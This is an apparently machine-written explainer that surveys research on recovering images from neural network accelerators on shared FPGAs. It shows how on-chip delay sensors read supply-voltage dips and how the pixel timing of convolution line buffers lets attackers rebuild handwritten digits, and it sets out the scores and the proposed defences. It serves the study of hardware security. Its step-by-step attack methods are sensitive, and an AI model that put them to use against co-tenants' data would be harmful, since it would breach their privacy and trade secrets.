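# Recovering the inputs and architecture of neural network accelerators on shared FPGAs from power traces

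## Shared FPGAs, neural network accelerators and the power sensor

A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip whose logic circuits the user configures after manufacture. Companies use FPGAs to run neural networks quickly and with little energy, and several cloud providers rent them out. A large FPGA often has room for more than one user's circuit, so researchers have proposed letting several users share a chip at the same time. Sharing creates a security problem because all the circuits on the chip draw current from the same supply, and the supply voltage changes slightly with what each circuit is computing. A user can build a sensor for that voltage out of ordinary FPGA logic. Researchers have used such readings to reconstruct images and speech that another user's neural network was processing, and to infer the network's layers and its layout in hardware.

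### How several users fit on one FPGA

An FPGA consists mostly of small logic blocks connected by wiring with programmable switches. Each block contains lookup tables and flip-flops. A lookup table stores the output for every combination of a few input bits, so it can implement any logic function of those bits. A flip-flop holds one bit from one clock tick to the next. The chip also has memory blocks, arithmetic units and connections to the outside. A designer describes a circuit in a hardware language, and software translates the description into a bitstream, a file that sets every table and switch. The chip then works as that circuit until someone loads another bitstream.

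*SoK* (Zeitouni, Dessouky and Sadeghi, 2020), a survey of the security of shared FPGAs, describes how partial reconfiguration lets an operator rewrite one region of the chip while the rest keeps running. A cloud provider can use this to divide the chip into a fixed part, called the shell, which manages memory and the link to the host computer, and several regions that different users, called tenants, fill with their own circuits. Tenants can also take turns using the whole chip, which is how commercial services work. Providers avoid placing tenants side by side because of security and privacy concerns, according to *Multi-Tenant Cloud FPGA* (Ahmed, Mandebi and colleagues, 2022). Academic groups have nevertheless worked on side-by-side sharing for years because it would leave less of an expensive chip idle.

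The attacks require a service that lets tenants load arbitrary circuits, because the attacker has to build a sensor. Some providers only let customers call a ready-made accelerator, and those customers cannot build one.

### What the tenants still share

Side-by-side tenants are logically isolated: no signal wire leads from one tenant's circuit to the other's. But both sit on the same power distribution network, which consists of a voltage regulator, a grid of supply wires and capacitors that hold small reserves of charge. Zeitouni and colleagues give the voltage drop in this network as the sum of two terms:

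V_drop = I·R + L·(di/dt)

Here I is the current, R the resistance of the wires, L their inductance (their opposition to a change in current) and di/dt the rate at which the current changes. The regulator compensates for the first term, which grows with steady consumption, and the capacitors compensate for the second, which grows with sudden changes. Neither reacts fast enough to a very sharp jump in demand, so the voltage briefly drops.

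Digital circuits constantly produce small jumps like these, because every signal that changes between 0 and 1 charges or discharges a tiny capacitance. The number of signals that change in a clock cycle, called the switching activity, depends on the data in the circuit. Placing the tenants' regions far apart helps against crosstalk, a different leak between neighbouring wires, but Zeitouni and colleagues point out that it does not prevent leakage through the power supply.

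Researchers first used the effect to attack encryption. In one experiment that Zeitouni and colleagues review, a sensor on the same chip as an AES encryption circuit collected enough data over 5,000 encryptions to recover the full secret key. When the sensor was on a second chip on the same board, recovering the key took 2.5 million encryptions.

### The sensor

Newer FPGAs have a built-in voltage monitor, but it is far too slow for these attacks. On one recent Xilinx family it takes 0.2 million samples per second. In *Power Side-Channel Attacks on BNN Accelerators in Remote FPGAs*, Moini, Tian and colleagues (2020) attacked binarized neural networks (BNNs), whose weights are all -1 or +1. The networks ran at 50 to 120 million clock cycles per second, and the researchers wanted a reading for every cycle, so they used a time-to-digital converter (TDC). A TDC tracks voltage by measuring how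 far a signal travels through logic in a fixed time. The signal travels less far when the voltage falls, because transistors switch more slowly.

A single reading on their 50 MHz board takes one clock cycle, or 20 nanoseconds. At the start of the cycle, a rising edge (a change from 0 to 1) enters an adjustable delay and then a chain of 256 stages. The edge takes about 25 picoseconds to pass through each stage. At the end of the cycle, 256 flip-flops, one per stage, record a 1 for each stage the edge has passed and a 0 for the others. The reading is the number of 1s, called the Hamming weight.

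Suppose the attacker sets the adjustable delay to 16.8 nanoseconds. That leaves 3.2 nanoseconds for the chain, enough for 128 stages, so the Hamming weight is 128. When the victim's circuit draws more current, the voltage falls and the sensor's logic slows by, say, half a percent. The adjustable delay now takes 16.884 nanoseconds and each stage a little over 25 picoseconds. The edge gets through only 124 stages before the cycle ends, so the Hamming weight drops to 124. Most of the change in this example comes from the long delay in front of the chain, which is why such a small slowdown is visible.

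The attacker has to calibrate the delay first. If it is badly wrong, the edge either never reaches the chain or always runs off its end, and the reading stays constant. Meyers's (2026) doctoral thesis on leakage from neural networks on FPGAs, *Methods for Security and Functional Safety in Reconfigurable AI Accelerators*, gives the usual target as a Hamming weight of about half the number of stages, so that the reading can both rise and fall. The attacker must recalibrate after a large change in temperature. Precision depends on the delay of one stage, since a smaller change does not affect the reading. Attackers therefore build the chain from the FPGA's carry logic, fast wiring intended for addition, where a stage takes between 5 and 25 picoseconds depending on the chip.

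A trace is the series of readings the sensor takes while the victim's network runs. A run is one inference, meaning one pass of an input through the trained network, and it yields one trace.

An older design, the ring-oscillator sensor, feeds the output of a chain of inverters back to its input and counts how often the loop flips between 0 and 1 in a given period. The count falls when the voltage falls. A precise count requires a long period, so the sensor averages over the cycle-to-cycle changes that a TDC can resolve.

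### What the victim computes

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. In a fully connected layer, each neuron multiplies every value from the previous layer by a separate weight and adds up the results. Training sets the weights, which stay the same during inference.

A convolution layer uses far fewer weights. It slides a small grid of them, the kernel, across the image. At each position it multiplies the weights by the pixels underneath and adds the products, which gives one value of the output. For a greyscale image I and a kernel w of three by three weights, the output at position (x, y) is

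O(x, y) = Σ w(a, b) · I(x+a, y+b), with a and b each running from 0 to 2.

The network that Moini and colleagues attacked classifies images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. Its first convolution layer has only 576 weights, in 64 kernels of nine, while its first fully connected layer has 1,568,000, because it connects 3,136 values to 500 neurons. Between such layers, a network usually has simpler steps. Max pooling, for example, keeps only the largest value in each small window. Another such step is a non-linear function, without which a stack of layers could compute no more than a single layer.

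In a binarized neural network, each weight is +1 or -1, so multiplying by a weight becomes addition or subtraction. If five of the nine weights in a kernel are +1 and four are -1, the circuit adds five pixels and subtracts the other four. This saves memory and chip area, which makes such networks popular on FPGAs and a convenient first target for attackers. The first layer also has binary weights, but its input is the image itself, with pixel values from 0 to 255, whereas the later layers in the digit network receive only values of -1 or +1. An attacker who wants to recover the image therefore has good reason to concentrate on the first layer.

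### Two kinds of accelerator

The circuit that performs these calculations is called an accelerator. *SIRA* (Umuroglu, Berganski and colleagues, 2025), a paper on making such circuits smaller, compares the two main ways to build one.

A dataflow accelerator is a custom circuit for one network. Each layer has its own arithmetic units and memory on the chip, and data stream from one layer to the next. This produces results with very little delay, but the whole network has to fit on the chip, and a new network requires a new circuit. Designers usually generate these circuits from a trained network with a tool such as FINN, which is open source and comes from the FPGA maker Xilinx. FINN can save chip area by folding, where one physical unit does the work of several neurons in turn.

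The alternative is a general processor for neural networks. It runs the layers one after another on a single array of multiply-and-add units, sized for demanding layers, and keeps the intermediate results in a buffer. It can run any network, but it adds delay and leaves part of the hardware idle during small layers. The Versatile Tensor Accelerator (VTA) is an open design of this type. *A Hardware-Software Blueprint for Flexible Deep Learning Specialization* (2018) describes a VTA with one module that fetches instructions and three that load data, compute and store results, and a compiler that translates each network into instructions for them. Some designs mix the two approaches. *FPGA-Based Neural Network Accelerators for Space Applications* (2025), a survey, mentions dataflow circuits that reuse hardware within a layer and general processors that run groups of layers as a pipeline.

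When a general processor works through the layers in order, each layer occupies a separate part of the power trace that an attacker records. In a FINN circuit, as Meyers notes, all the layers are active at once, so their power use overlaps.

### What the attacker can and cannot do

Most of the attacks share a threat model in which the victim is a tenant running a neural network and the attacker is a tenant on the same chip running a sensor. In Moini and colleagues' version, the attacker has no physical access to the chip and shares neither logic nor input and output connections with the victim. The victim's images may arrive encrypted, and the answers leave over a secure channel, so the attacker sees neither. Moini and colleagues also rule out crosstalk from the wires that carry the input, since reading the image there would make the attack trivial. The attacker can therefore measure only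 the voltage. Encrypting the images in transit does not protect against this, because the accelerator has to work on the decrypted image. The attack papers leave aside methods for computing on encrypted data because those methods are so slow.

Etim, Erol and Szefer (2026) acknowledge in *ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs* that Amazon's F2 service, like F1 before it, allocates each FPGA to one customer at a time. The experiments therefore place the victim's network and the attacker's sensor together in one researcher's design. The threat could also arise without cloud sharing. Moini and colleagues point to chips where a company combines its own accelerator with circuit blocks bought from outside suppliers, any of which could contain a hidden sensor.

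Many attacks also begin with profiling, in which the attacker runs known inputs or known networks on their own board to learn how the traces relate to them. Méndez Real and Salvador (2021), in *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Embedded Neural Networks*, write that the attacker is normally assumed to have full control and knowledge of an exact copy of the victim's system, which is a strong requirement. Manufacturing leaves slight differences between chips of the same model, so Meyers argues that a fair test must use one board for profiling and another as the victim.

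Attackers may want the input or the network. Recovering the input violates the privacy of whoever supplied it. Etim and colleagues give the example of a medical service whose co-tenant learns whether scans look malignant or benign, and note that an image's category can be sensitive even if none of its pixels are recovered. The network is a trade secret. A good model takes a lot of data and repeated experiments to develop, and Tian, Moini and colleagues, in *Remote Power Attacks on the Versatile Tensor Accelerator in Multi-Tenant FPGAs*, include the structure and types of a model's layers among the things a company may need to keep confidential. A full copy would also require the weights, which Meyers considers much harder to extract than the architecture, especially from FPGA accelerators that do many calculations in parallel.

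The two goals are connected because Etim and colleagues assume an attacker who already knows the victim's architecture, for instance that it is VGG-19, a published image classifier with 19 layers of weights. Their attack also works better if the attacker knows the microarchitecture, which is how the network is mapped to circuits: how many operations run in parallel, in what order, and how the circuit reads its memory. The same network can produce quite different traces on two accelerators. An attacker who doesn't know the architecture or microarchitecture might first have to recover them from the power traces.

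## How a convolution circuit reveals the pixels it processes

An attacker who knows how the victim's first layer works can use the timing of a voltage reading to tell which pixels the circuit was processing. The size of the voltage drop gives some information about the pixels' values.

### From time in the trace to position in the image

A three-by-three convolution kernel needs nine pixels at each position, and neighbouring positions share six of them. To avoid fetching the shared pixels from memory again, many accelerators keep the most recent rows of the image in a shift register called a line buffer.

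The line buffer in Moini and colleagues' circuit has three rows of 28 places. In each clock cycle, one new pixel enters the first row and every other pixel moves along by one place. A pixel that reaches the end of a row continues into the next row, and after the third row the circuit discards it. The last three places of each row feed the arithmetic. Because each buffer row is as long as a row of the image, these nine places hold a three-by-three patch of the image, except in a few cycles when the patch straddles the edge. The patch moves by one pixel per cycle.

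An adder tree then adds or subtracts the nine pixels in pairs, according to the weights, and combines the results until one number is left. The tree finishes within the same clock cycle, so the circuit takes in one pixel and produces one output per cycle.

A 28 by 28 image takes 784 cycles for each kernel, one per pixel. Counting from zero, the pixel in row r and column c enters the buffer in cycle 28r + c and reaches the arithmetic a fixed number of cycles later. For example, the pixel in row 10, column 5 enters in cycle 285. An attacker who knows when the layer started and how wide the image is can arrange the 784 power readings in a grid to get a rough picture.

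### An example by hand

Suppose a row of the image begins with the pixels 0, 0, 255, 255, 0, where 0 is black and 255 is white. Everything else nearby is black, so only one row of the kernel matters. Its weights are +1, -1 and +1. The circuit subtracts the middle pixel from the left one, then adds the right one to get the output.

| Cycle | New pixel | Pixels under the kernel | Left minus middle | Output | Sums that change |
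|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | neither |
| 2 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | neither |
| 3 | 255 | 0, 0, 255 | 0 | 255 | output |
| 4 | 255 | 0, 255, 255 | -255 | 0 | both |
| 5 | 0 | 255, 255, 0 | 0 | 0 | left minus middle |
| 6 | 0 | 255, 0, 0 | 255 | 255 | both |
| 7 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | both |
| 8 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | neither |

The arithmetic is idle in cycles 1, 2 and 8 because black pixels replace black pixels and every sum stays at zero. A black background therefore barely shows in the power trace. The output does not change in cycle 5 either, but the circuit still draws extra current because the intermediate sum changes.

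Two white pixels cause five active cycles, so the picture in the trace is wider than the original. This happens because the activity in each cycle depends on both the old patch and the new one, which together cover four columns, or 12 pixels for a three-by-three kernel. The white pixels cause activity again 28 and 56 cycles later, when they have moved to the second and third rows of the buffer, so the picture is also taller.

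A large white area would also draw little extra power, since white pixels would replace white pixels and the sums would stay the same, but the strokes of a handwritten digit are too thin for this to matter much. Moini and colleagues measured the supply voltage from outside the chip while their circuit processed a digit with 125 foreground (stroke) pixels. The voltage dropped by up to about 6 millivolts, with larger drops in the cycles when a foreground pixel first reached the arithmetic circuitry.

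### Bit changes and brightness

Sanjaya, Jayasena and Mishra (2025), in *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures*, give the standard formula for the power that a circuit uses for switching:

P = α·C·V²·f

The capacitance C that the circuit has to charge, the supply voltage V and the clock frequency f stay practically constant while a network runs. The activity factor α, the share of transistors that switch, varies with the data. Attackers usually estimate α from the Hamming distance between successive values, which is the number of bits that differ.

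The Hamming distance between two pixel values can be very different from their difference in brightness. The grey values 127 and 128 look the same to a person, but in binary they are 01111111 and 10000000, so a 128 that follows a 127 changes all eight bits. If the previous pixel was black, a 127 changes seven bits and a 128 changes only one. Etim and colleagues use this pair to illustrate why a voltage reading does not measure brightness. When the previous value is zero, the Hamming distance equals the Hamming weight of the new value, which is why some attacks classify images by the Hamming weights of their pixels.

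The sums in the adder tree follow the same rule, and subtraction can make a small difference in value change many bits. Digital circuits normally store negative numbers in two's complement, where -1 is all 1s. Only a perfectly uniform background causes no such changes. If the background pixels vary between 0 and 1 and the weight is -1, nearly every bit of a sum can change even though the picture still looks black.

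*MaskedNet* (Dubey, Cammarota and Aysu, 2019) gives direct evidence that counting bit changes in an adder tree predicts real power use. They tried to recover the weights of a binarized network on an FPGA using known inputs. For each of the 16 possible combinations of four weights, they calculated how many bits would change from one cycle to the next in the registers between the adder tree's stages, and compared this with the measured power. After 45,000 measurements, the correct combination correlated with the power at over 99.99% confidence. The only other combination that did so was its exact negative, which produces almost the same bit changes. They needed that many measurements because four weights affect only a small part of the circuit's total power.

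Brightness is still a fair proxy when an image is mainly black and white. Black has no 1s and white has eight, so a change from one to the other switches all eight bits. The digit images are close to this. The relationship is looser for greyscale images in general, since the correlation between brightness and the number of 1s is about 0.61 over all 256 pixel values. Etim and colleagues call the assumption that power follows brightness idealized, and say it holds only if brighter pixels cause more switching in the particular circuit and images. When they recorded smooth grey gradients with an on-chip sensor, the reconstructions showed separate bands of grey, which they attribute to the sensor's limited resolution. Hamming weight would also distort a gradient, because it has only nine levels and repeatedly rises and falls as the pixels get brighter.

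### Why attackers choose the first layer

Later layers receive values that earlier layers have already combined, so their power use has a much less direct connection to the original pixels.

The attacker also benefits from the first layer usually being a convolution, where each output depends on a few neighbouring pixels. Dubey and colleagues' network began with a fully connected layer, whose adder tree summed all 784 pixels at once. A reading from such a circuit depends on the whole image, so its timing does not correspond to any particular part of the image.

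### The first attack, with an oscilloscope

Wei, Luo and colleagues (2018) were the first to recover images from the power use of a neural network accelerator, in *I Know What You See*. They assumed the attacker was an insider, such as someone at the company hosting the accelerator, who could connect measuring equipment or hide a monitoring circuit in the hardware. The attacker knew the network's structure and the image size, but not the weights.

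The victim was a binarized network for handwritten digits on a Xilinx Spartan-6 FPGA. Its first layer had 64 kernels and used a line buffer. The researchers placed a 1-ohm resistor in the power supply line and recorded the voltage across it with an oscilloscope at 2.5 billion samples per second. In a simulation of the line buffer and its arithmetic, the arithmetic accounted for more than 80% of the power. The arithmetic's share matters because white pixels also cause switching as they move through the rest of the buffer, when they are not under the kernel.

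Capacitance in the power supply spreads the current of one clock cycle into the next. An attacker who identifies pixels by when they are processed can tolerate little of this overlap, and the raw measurements were too distorted to use directly. Wei and colleagues fitted a capacitor's charging and discharging curve to each cycle, used it to predict how much current would carry over, and subtracted that amount from the cycles that followed.

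Background detection, one of two methods tried, needs no profiling and only a single power trace from one kernel. The attacker counts how many cycles fall into each range of power. Background cycles form a peak at the low end, and the attacker sets a threshold where the count drops most sharply. The attacker then marks pixels from cycles below the threshold as background and the rest as foreground, which produces a silhouette.

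The second method, the power template, can recover shades of grey, but the attacker must first run known images on the victim's own accelerator. A single power reading cannot determine the 12 pixels behind it, which have 256¹² (about 8 × 10²⁸) possible combinations. But each kernel adds and subtracts the same pixels differently, so readings from several kernels together can help identify them. Wei and colleagues measured power while running 300 known images through nine kernels, then stored the 12 pixels of each cycle with the nine corresponding readings.

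To recover an unknown image, they looked up stored entries with similar power values, which left an average of 1,571 candidates per cycle in the setting they chose. Since the same pixel is used in several cycles, they then searched for candidates whose overlapping pixels agreed. A separate neural network recognized 89.8% of the digits recovered this way, compared with 15% when they simply averaged the candidates.

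The table compares the two methods on the same recognition test, showing how many of the recovered digits the separate network recognized. The network recognized 99.2% of the original digits.

| Method | 3×3 kernel | 5×5 kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Background detection | 81.6% | 64.6% |
| Power template | 89.8% | 79% |

Background detection also labelled 86.2% of pixels correctly with the smaller kernel, but this figure overstates the quality of the recovery because most of a digit image is background. When Wei and colleagues set the threshold so high that parts of the strokes disappeared, about 83% of pixels were still correct, although recognition fell sharply. The larger kernel did worse because a single foreground pixel anywhere under it makes a cycle active. This thickened the strokes so much that the network often classified other digits as 8s.

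The digit images suited both methods. Background detection requires a large, plain background, and Wei and colleagues built the template from the same collection of digits as the test images. They also applied both methods to one mammogram, using the same template. Background detection recovered the outline of the breast, and the template also showed the tissue getting lighter towards the centre. They expected colour images, or images unlike those used for profiling, to require much more data.

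### Replacing the oscilloscope with a sensor on the chip

In *An Inside Job* (2018), Schellenberg, Gnad and colleagues recovered encryption keys with delay sensors on the victim's chip. A tenant can load such a sensor remotely, so the attacker no longer needs an insider's access to the board.

Moini and colleagues' TDC is much coarser, however. It gives a single whole number per clock cycle, while Wei and colleagues' oscilloscope recorded the shape of the voltage change within each cycle. Moini and colleagues used both an external converter and an on-chip sensor on one board, which lacked the capacitors that normally smooth the supply. They averaged 10 runs for the external measurement and 100 for the on-chip one. They also had to filter slow voltage drift out of the on-chip trace before applying a threshold to it.

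Averaging requires the victim to process the same image many times. Moini and colleagues consider this realistic for video, such as surveillance footage that changes little between frames. Wei and colleagues' background detection needed only one trace, so an image that the victim processed only once was already at risk from an attacker with an oscilloscope.

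## Recovering handwritten digits from a binarized network

Moini and colleagues adapted Wei and colleagues' background detection to a sensor on the victim's chip and described the attack in two papers. *Remote Power Side-Channel Attacks on BNN Accelerators in FPGAs*, by Moini, Tian and colleagues, appeared at the 2021 DATE conference on chip design and covers three boards in the researchers' laboratories. The longer journal version adds trials on Amazon's F1 cloud service, tests with altered images and a step that cleans up the recovered images.

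The victim network has two convolution layers with 64 kernels each, followed by two fully connected layers. Trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, it classified 98.24% of the test digits correctly. The attack uses only the 784 clock cycles in which the first layer applies its first kernel to the image. The accelerator processes kernels one at a time, so no other kernel runs during those cycles.

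The researchers first used the ChipWhisperer CW305, a board built for power measurements. They then used two ordinary Xilinx development boards, the ZCU104 and the VCU118, without modifying the hardware. On the F1 service, which uses the same model of chip as the VCU118, they again loaded both the victim and the sensor themselves, as separate circuits with no direct connection.

Etim and colleagues write that the victim in these experiments ran at 1 to 5 MHz, but Moini and colleagues list 50 MHz for the ChipWhisperer, 100 MHz for the VCU118 and 120 MHz for the other two boards. The difference matters because a slow victim gives the sensor time for several readings per pixel. In these experiments, the sensor took one reading per pixel in each run.

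### From readings to a picture

The sensor stores its 784 readings in on-chip memory, and the attacker collects them after the convolution finishes. At 120 MHz, the recording lasts 6.5 microseconds. In the experiments, the sensor ran on the victim's clock and the recording began at a known moment, so the researchers knew which pixel each reading belonged to.

The attacker records many runs of the same image and averages the readings for each cycle. One run is not enough because each reading is a whole number of stages in the sensor's delay chain, and on the ChipWhisperer the averaged and filtered readings differed by no more than about 1.2 stages. Random noise allows averaging to resolve fractions of a stage. If the signal gets through 127.3 stages on average, some readings come out as 127, others as 128 and a few further off, and their mean approaches 127.3. As long as the noise is independent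 from run to run, the error of the mean shrinks with the square root of the number of runs. Averaging 100 runs reduces the error to a tenth of that of a single run, and averaging 3,000 reduces it to about a 55th.

The averaged trace still contains slow changes in supply voltage that are unrelated to individual pixels. A high-pass filter removes them by subtracting the mean of the previous ten readings from each cycle's reading. The attacker then takes the absolute value of the result.

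Suppose the averaged reading is 128 over a black background and drops to 127 for four cycles as the circuit processes a stroke of the digit. The filter gives these values:

| Cycle | Averaged reading | Mean of previous ten | Difference, ignoring sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background before the stroke | 128 | 128 | 0 |
| Stroke, first cycle | 127 | 128 | 1.0 |
| Stroke, second cycle | 127 | 127.9 | 0.9 |
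| Stroke, third cycle | 127 | 127.8 | 0.8 |
| Stroke, fourth cycle | 127 | 127.7 | 0.7 |
| Next seven background cycles | 128 | 127.6 | 0.4 |

A threshold of 0.5 separates the stroke from the background in this example. Slow drift hardly affects the result. If the readings also fell steadily by 0.01 stages per cycle, the filter would leave only 0.055 of a stage. But the stroke's own readings enter the mean that the filter subtracts, so the stroke fades as it continues, and the background just after it no longer gives zero. If an area lowered the reading by the same amount for more than ten cycles, its beginning would still show, but everything after the tenth cycle would disappear.

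The attacker counts how many cycles fall in each range of values and, much as Wei and colleagues did, sets the threshold where the counts drop away from the background peak. When Moini and colleagues measured the ChipWhisperer's voltage from outside the chip, they divided 0 to 6 millivolts into 40 ranges, and the counts dropped over five of them just below 2 millivolts. Each cycle above the threshold becomes a white pixel (value 255), and each cycle below it becomes a black one.

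The conference paper stops at this black-and-white picture. The journal version adds a denoising step, the Rudin-Osher-Fatemi algorithm, to remove stray pixels. Given a noisy image f, the algorithm looks for an image u that makes the following sum as small as possible:

Σ |∇u| + (1/2λ) · Σ (u − f)²

Here ∇u stands for the differences between neighbouring pixels of u, and λ sets the strength of the smoothing. The first term penalizes contrast between neighbours, and the second penalizes changes to the noisy image. A stray white pixel on a black background contrasts with its neighbours on every side, so darkening it reduces the first term a lot and requires changing only one pixel. A pixel inside a stroke has mostly white neighbours, so there is less to gain from darkening it. The smoothing produces shades of grey again, but these are not measurements of the original shades.

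None of these steps uses the network's weights. Méndez Real and Salvador list the network's parameters among the things this attacker must know, but Moini and colleagues state that the attack works without them.

### What a score of 79% means

The journal version reports a best result of 79%. This figure is a normalized cross-correlation, which measures how similar two images are:

NCC = Σ (A − Ā)(B − B̄) / √( Σ (A − Ā)² · Σ (B − B̄)² )

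A and B are the values of the pixels at the same position in the original and the recovered image, Ā and B̄ are the mean values of the two images, and each sum runs over all 784 positions. A position raises the score if both pixels are brighter than the mean of their own image or both are darker, and lowers it if one is brighter and the other darker. The denominator keeps the score, which is Pearson's correlation coefficient, between -1 and 1. A score of 1 means the images are identical apart from overall brightness and contrast, and 0 means there is no linear relationship between them.

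The share of correct pixels would again overstate the quality of the recovery. The researchers took most of their scores from the digit with 125 foreground pixels. For that digit, an entirely black picture would get 84% of the 784 pixels right without containing any information about the digit. A picture with 125 white pixels scattered at random would get 73% right on average, but its normalized cross-correlation would be about 0. The black picture's normalized cross-correlation is undefined, because every pixel equals the mean and the formula divides zero by zero.

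A score of 0.79 can mean that far more than 79% of the pixels are correct. Suppose the original digit is pure black and white, and the attacker finds all 125 foreground pixels but also marks 58 background pixels as white. The score is then 0.79, with 93% of the pixels correct. A picture that misses 42 of the foreground pixels and adds none gets the same score, with 95% of the pixels correct. The first picture would show a thickened digit and the second might have gaps in its strokes, so pictures with equal scores may not be equally easy to read.

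### Scores and the number of runs

The table gives the results for that digit, a 6, with the sensor right next to the victim's circuit. The scores were lower when the sensor was farther away.

| Platform | Runs averaged | Score before denoising | Score after denoising |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZCU104 | 3,000 | 0.745 | 0.791 |
| VCU118 | 3,000 | 0.678 | 0.738 |
| Amazon F1 | 6,000 | 0.671 | 0.716 |

The conference paper's best score, 75%, is the ZCU104 result before denoising, so the rise to 79% in the journal version comes from denoising the image and not from a better measurement. Amazon's chips gave nearly the same quality as the VCU118, though with twice as many runs and the provider's interface circuitry active on the chip.

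Adding runs raises the score sharply at first. On the ZCU104, Moini and colleagues got a score of 0.19 from 100 runs, 0.61 from 500, 0.65 from 1,000 and 0.75 from 3,000, all before denoising. They considered the digit recognizable after about 200 runs. In later tests with 6,000 runs, the denoised score on the same board reached 0.82 or 0.83. More runs would probably not bring it close to 1, because averaging removes noise but does not restore the shades of grey that the threshold discards or reverse the kernel's thickening of the strokes.

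The researchers also calculated the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares local patterns in two images and equals 1 when the images are identical. They used windows 11 pixels wide, and the SSIM rose with the number of runs much as the cross-correlation did. Méndez Real and Salvador put the SSIM results at around 0.8.

Méndez Real and Salvador doubt that a victim would process the same image so many times. If a network processes each frame of a 30-frame-per-second video once, 200 runs take about 7 seconds and 3,000 take 100 seconds. A camera pointed at a parked car could supply that many nearly identical frames, but someone walking past would leave the picture long before then. A hospital's network might process a scan only once.

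An attacker might need fewer runs by using more of the data from each run. The first layer processes the image 64 times, once per kernel, but the attack uses only the first pass. Wei and colleagues found that the choice of kernel barely affected background detection. With the best threshold for each kernel, the recognition rate was 81.6% for one and 81.8% for another. If the passes are about equally informative, averaging all 64 would give 3,000 recordings in 47 runs. Moini and colleagues did not try this. They suggest studying several kernels together, but to extract the weights.

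### Changing the background

The background of an MNIST digit has a value of exactly 0, which is rare in photographs. To find out how much the attack depends on it, Moini and colleagues made four copies of the 6 in which they replaced the background with a uniform value of 1, 10, 30 or 50. They averaged 6,000 runs of each copy. These are the scores after denoising:

| Background value | 0 | 1 | 10 | 30 | 50 |
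|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZCU104 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| VCU118 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

An invisible change from 0 to 1 lowered the ZCU104's score from 0.75 to 0.46 before denoising and by 0.2 after it. The denoised digit remained recognizable in every case.

The researchers explain that a background of 0 minimizes activity in the adder tree, which makes the foreground stand out more. This does not fully explain the results. If only changes between cycles used power, a uniform background of 1 should use as little as a uniform background of 0, because the sums stay the same in both. If larger values caused more activity, a background of 50 should be much worse than a background of 1, but on the ZCU104 it was slightly better. The two boards also differed. At a background of 1, the VCU118 lost only 0.06, compared with 0.20 for the ZCU104, but at a background of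 10 the VCU118 lost 0.13. The circuit evidently has some activity that the simple model leaves out, and the experiment does not identify it.

All these backgrounds were also perfectly uniform. A photograph of a street has edges and texture, which would leave few quiet cycles for choosing a threshold.

### Images that differ slightly from run to run

Two video frames of a motionless scene are rarely identical, because the camera adds a little noise to each pixel. To imitate this, Moini and colleagues made 6,000 noisy versions of the 6. In each version they flipped the lowest bit of every pixel with a fixed probability, which changes the pixel's value by 1. They recorded one run of each version and averaged the traces. In a second test they flipped the lowest two bits together. The scores after denoising were as follows:

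| Probability of a flip | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZCU104, lowest bit | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| VCU118, lowest bit | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| ZCU104, lowest two bits | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| VCU118, lowest two bits | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.63 |

Random flips did limited harm on the ZCU104 and somewhat more on the VCU118. They cause extra switching in the background, but in different places in each version. Averaging over thousands of versions probably spreads this switching evenly, and the filter removes anything uniform. The victim therefore does not have to process exactly the same image each time, which makes the video scenario more plausible, but the researchers did not test images with moving objects.

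In the last column, every lowest bit flips, so all 6,000 images are the same again, with a background of 1 instead of 0. This column is therefore almost a repeat of the experiment with the changed background and doesn't really test noise. The ZCU104 scored 0.63 here and 0.62 in that experiment, while the VCU118 scored 0.64 and 0.70. Differences of a few hundredths between other entries may therefore mean little.

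### Clothing instead of digits

Fashion-MNIST is a collection of greyscale pictures of clothes in the same 28 by 28 pixel format as the digits. Moini and colleagues tried to recover four of them (a coat, a dress, a pullover and a T-shirt) on the ZCU104 and the VCU118, with 6,000 runs each. The outlines were recognizable, but the texture of the fabric was missing.

The procedure would lose the texture even with a perfect sensor. The threshold allows only two values, so a grey sleeve and a white collar both come out white if they cause enough switching. A garment is also much wider than a pen stroke, and across a broad area of similar brightness the sums change little from cycle to cycle. The filter suppresses whatever steady signal remains after about ten cycles. The attack works best at the edges of such a shape and recovers essentially a silhouette. This loses little of a digit but would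 remove nearly everything that identifies a person's face.

### How far the digit results go

The scores for different platforms, numbers of runs, backgrounds and bit flips all come from recovering the same handwritten 6. The researchers also recovered images of the other nine digits and judged by eye that all ten were recognizable. They did not count how many recovered digits a separate network could classify, as Wei and colleagues had done with 500 digits, so it is unknown how often the remote attack would make one digit look like another.

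A single digit is also a weak basis for comparison because some digits are harder to recover than others. With the same kernel size, Wei and colleagues found that recognition of 3s, 7s and 9s was below average. With their larger kernel, 1s and 4s were also harder to recognize, while about 90% of the 8s were recognizable. A 6 might be easier or harder than average to recover with the on-chip sensor.

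It was also unclear whether the attack would work on networks with ordinary weights. Moini and colleagues thought it might, since such networks need multipliers, which could increase power consumption. Etim and colleagues argue that binary weights produce particularly strong and distinct signatures, and that an ordinary network leaves subtler, more complex traces. Both could be right, because a circuit can use more power and still produce traces that are harder to interpret.

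Moini and colleagues suggest defending against the attack by scrambling the order in which the convolution circuit processes pixels, with a different order for each image. The attacker could then no longer tell a pixel's position from the time of the reading. If the order also changed each time the same image was processed, averaging would mix readings from different pixels. But a line buffer reduces memory accesses, and an arbitrary order would lose much of that benefit. Moini and colleagues did not build the defence, and Méndez Real and Salvador note that its overhead and effectiveness still need testing.

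## Recovering images and speech with trained reconstruction models

Moini and colleagues could match each reading to a pixel. In a FINN circuit, however, all the layers run at once, so each reading mixes activity from several parts of the network and an attacker cannot recover the image by arranging the readings in a grid. Researchers at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology therefore trained a second neural network to convert traces into images. This network learns from examples how traces relate to images, so the attacker does not have to work out which reading belongs to which pixel.

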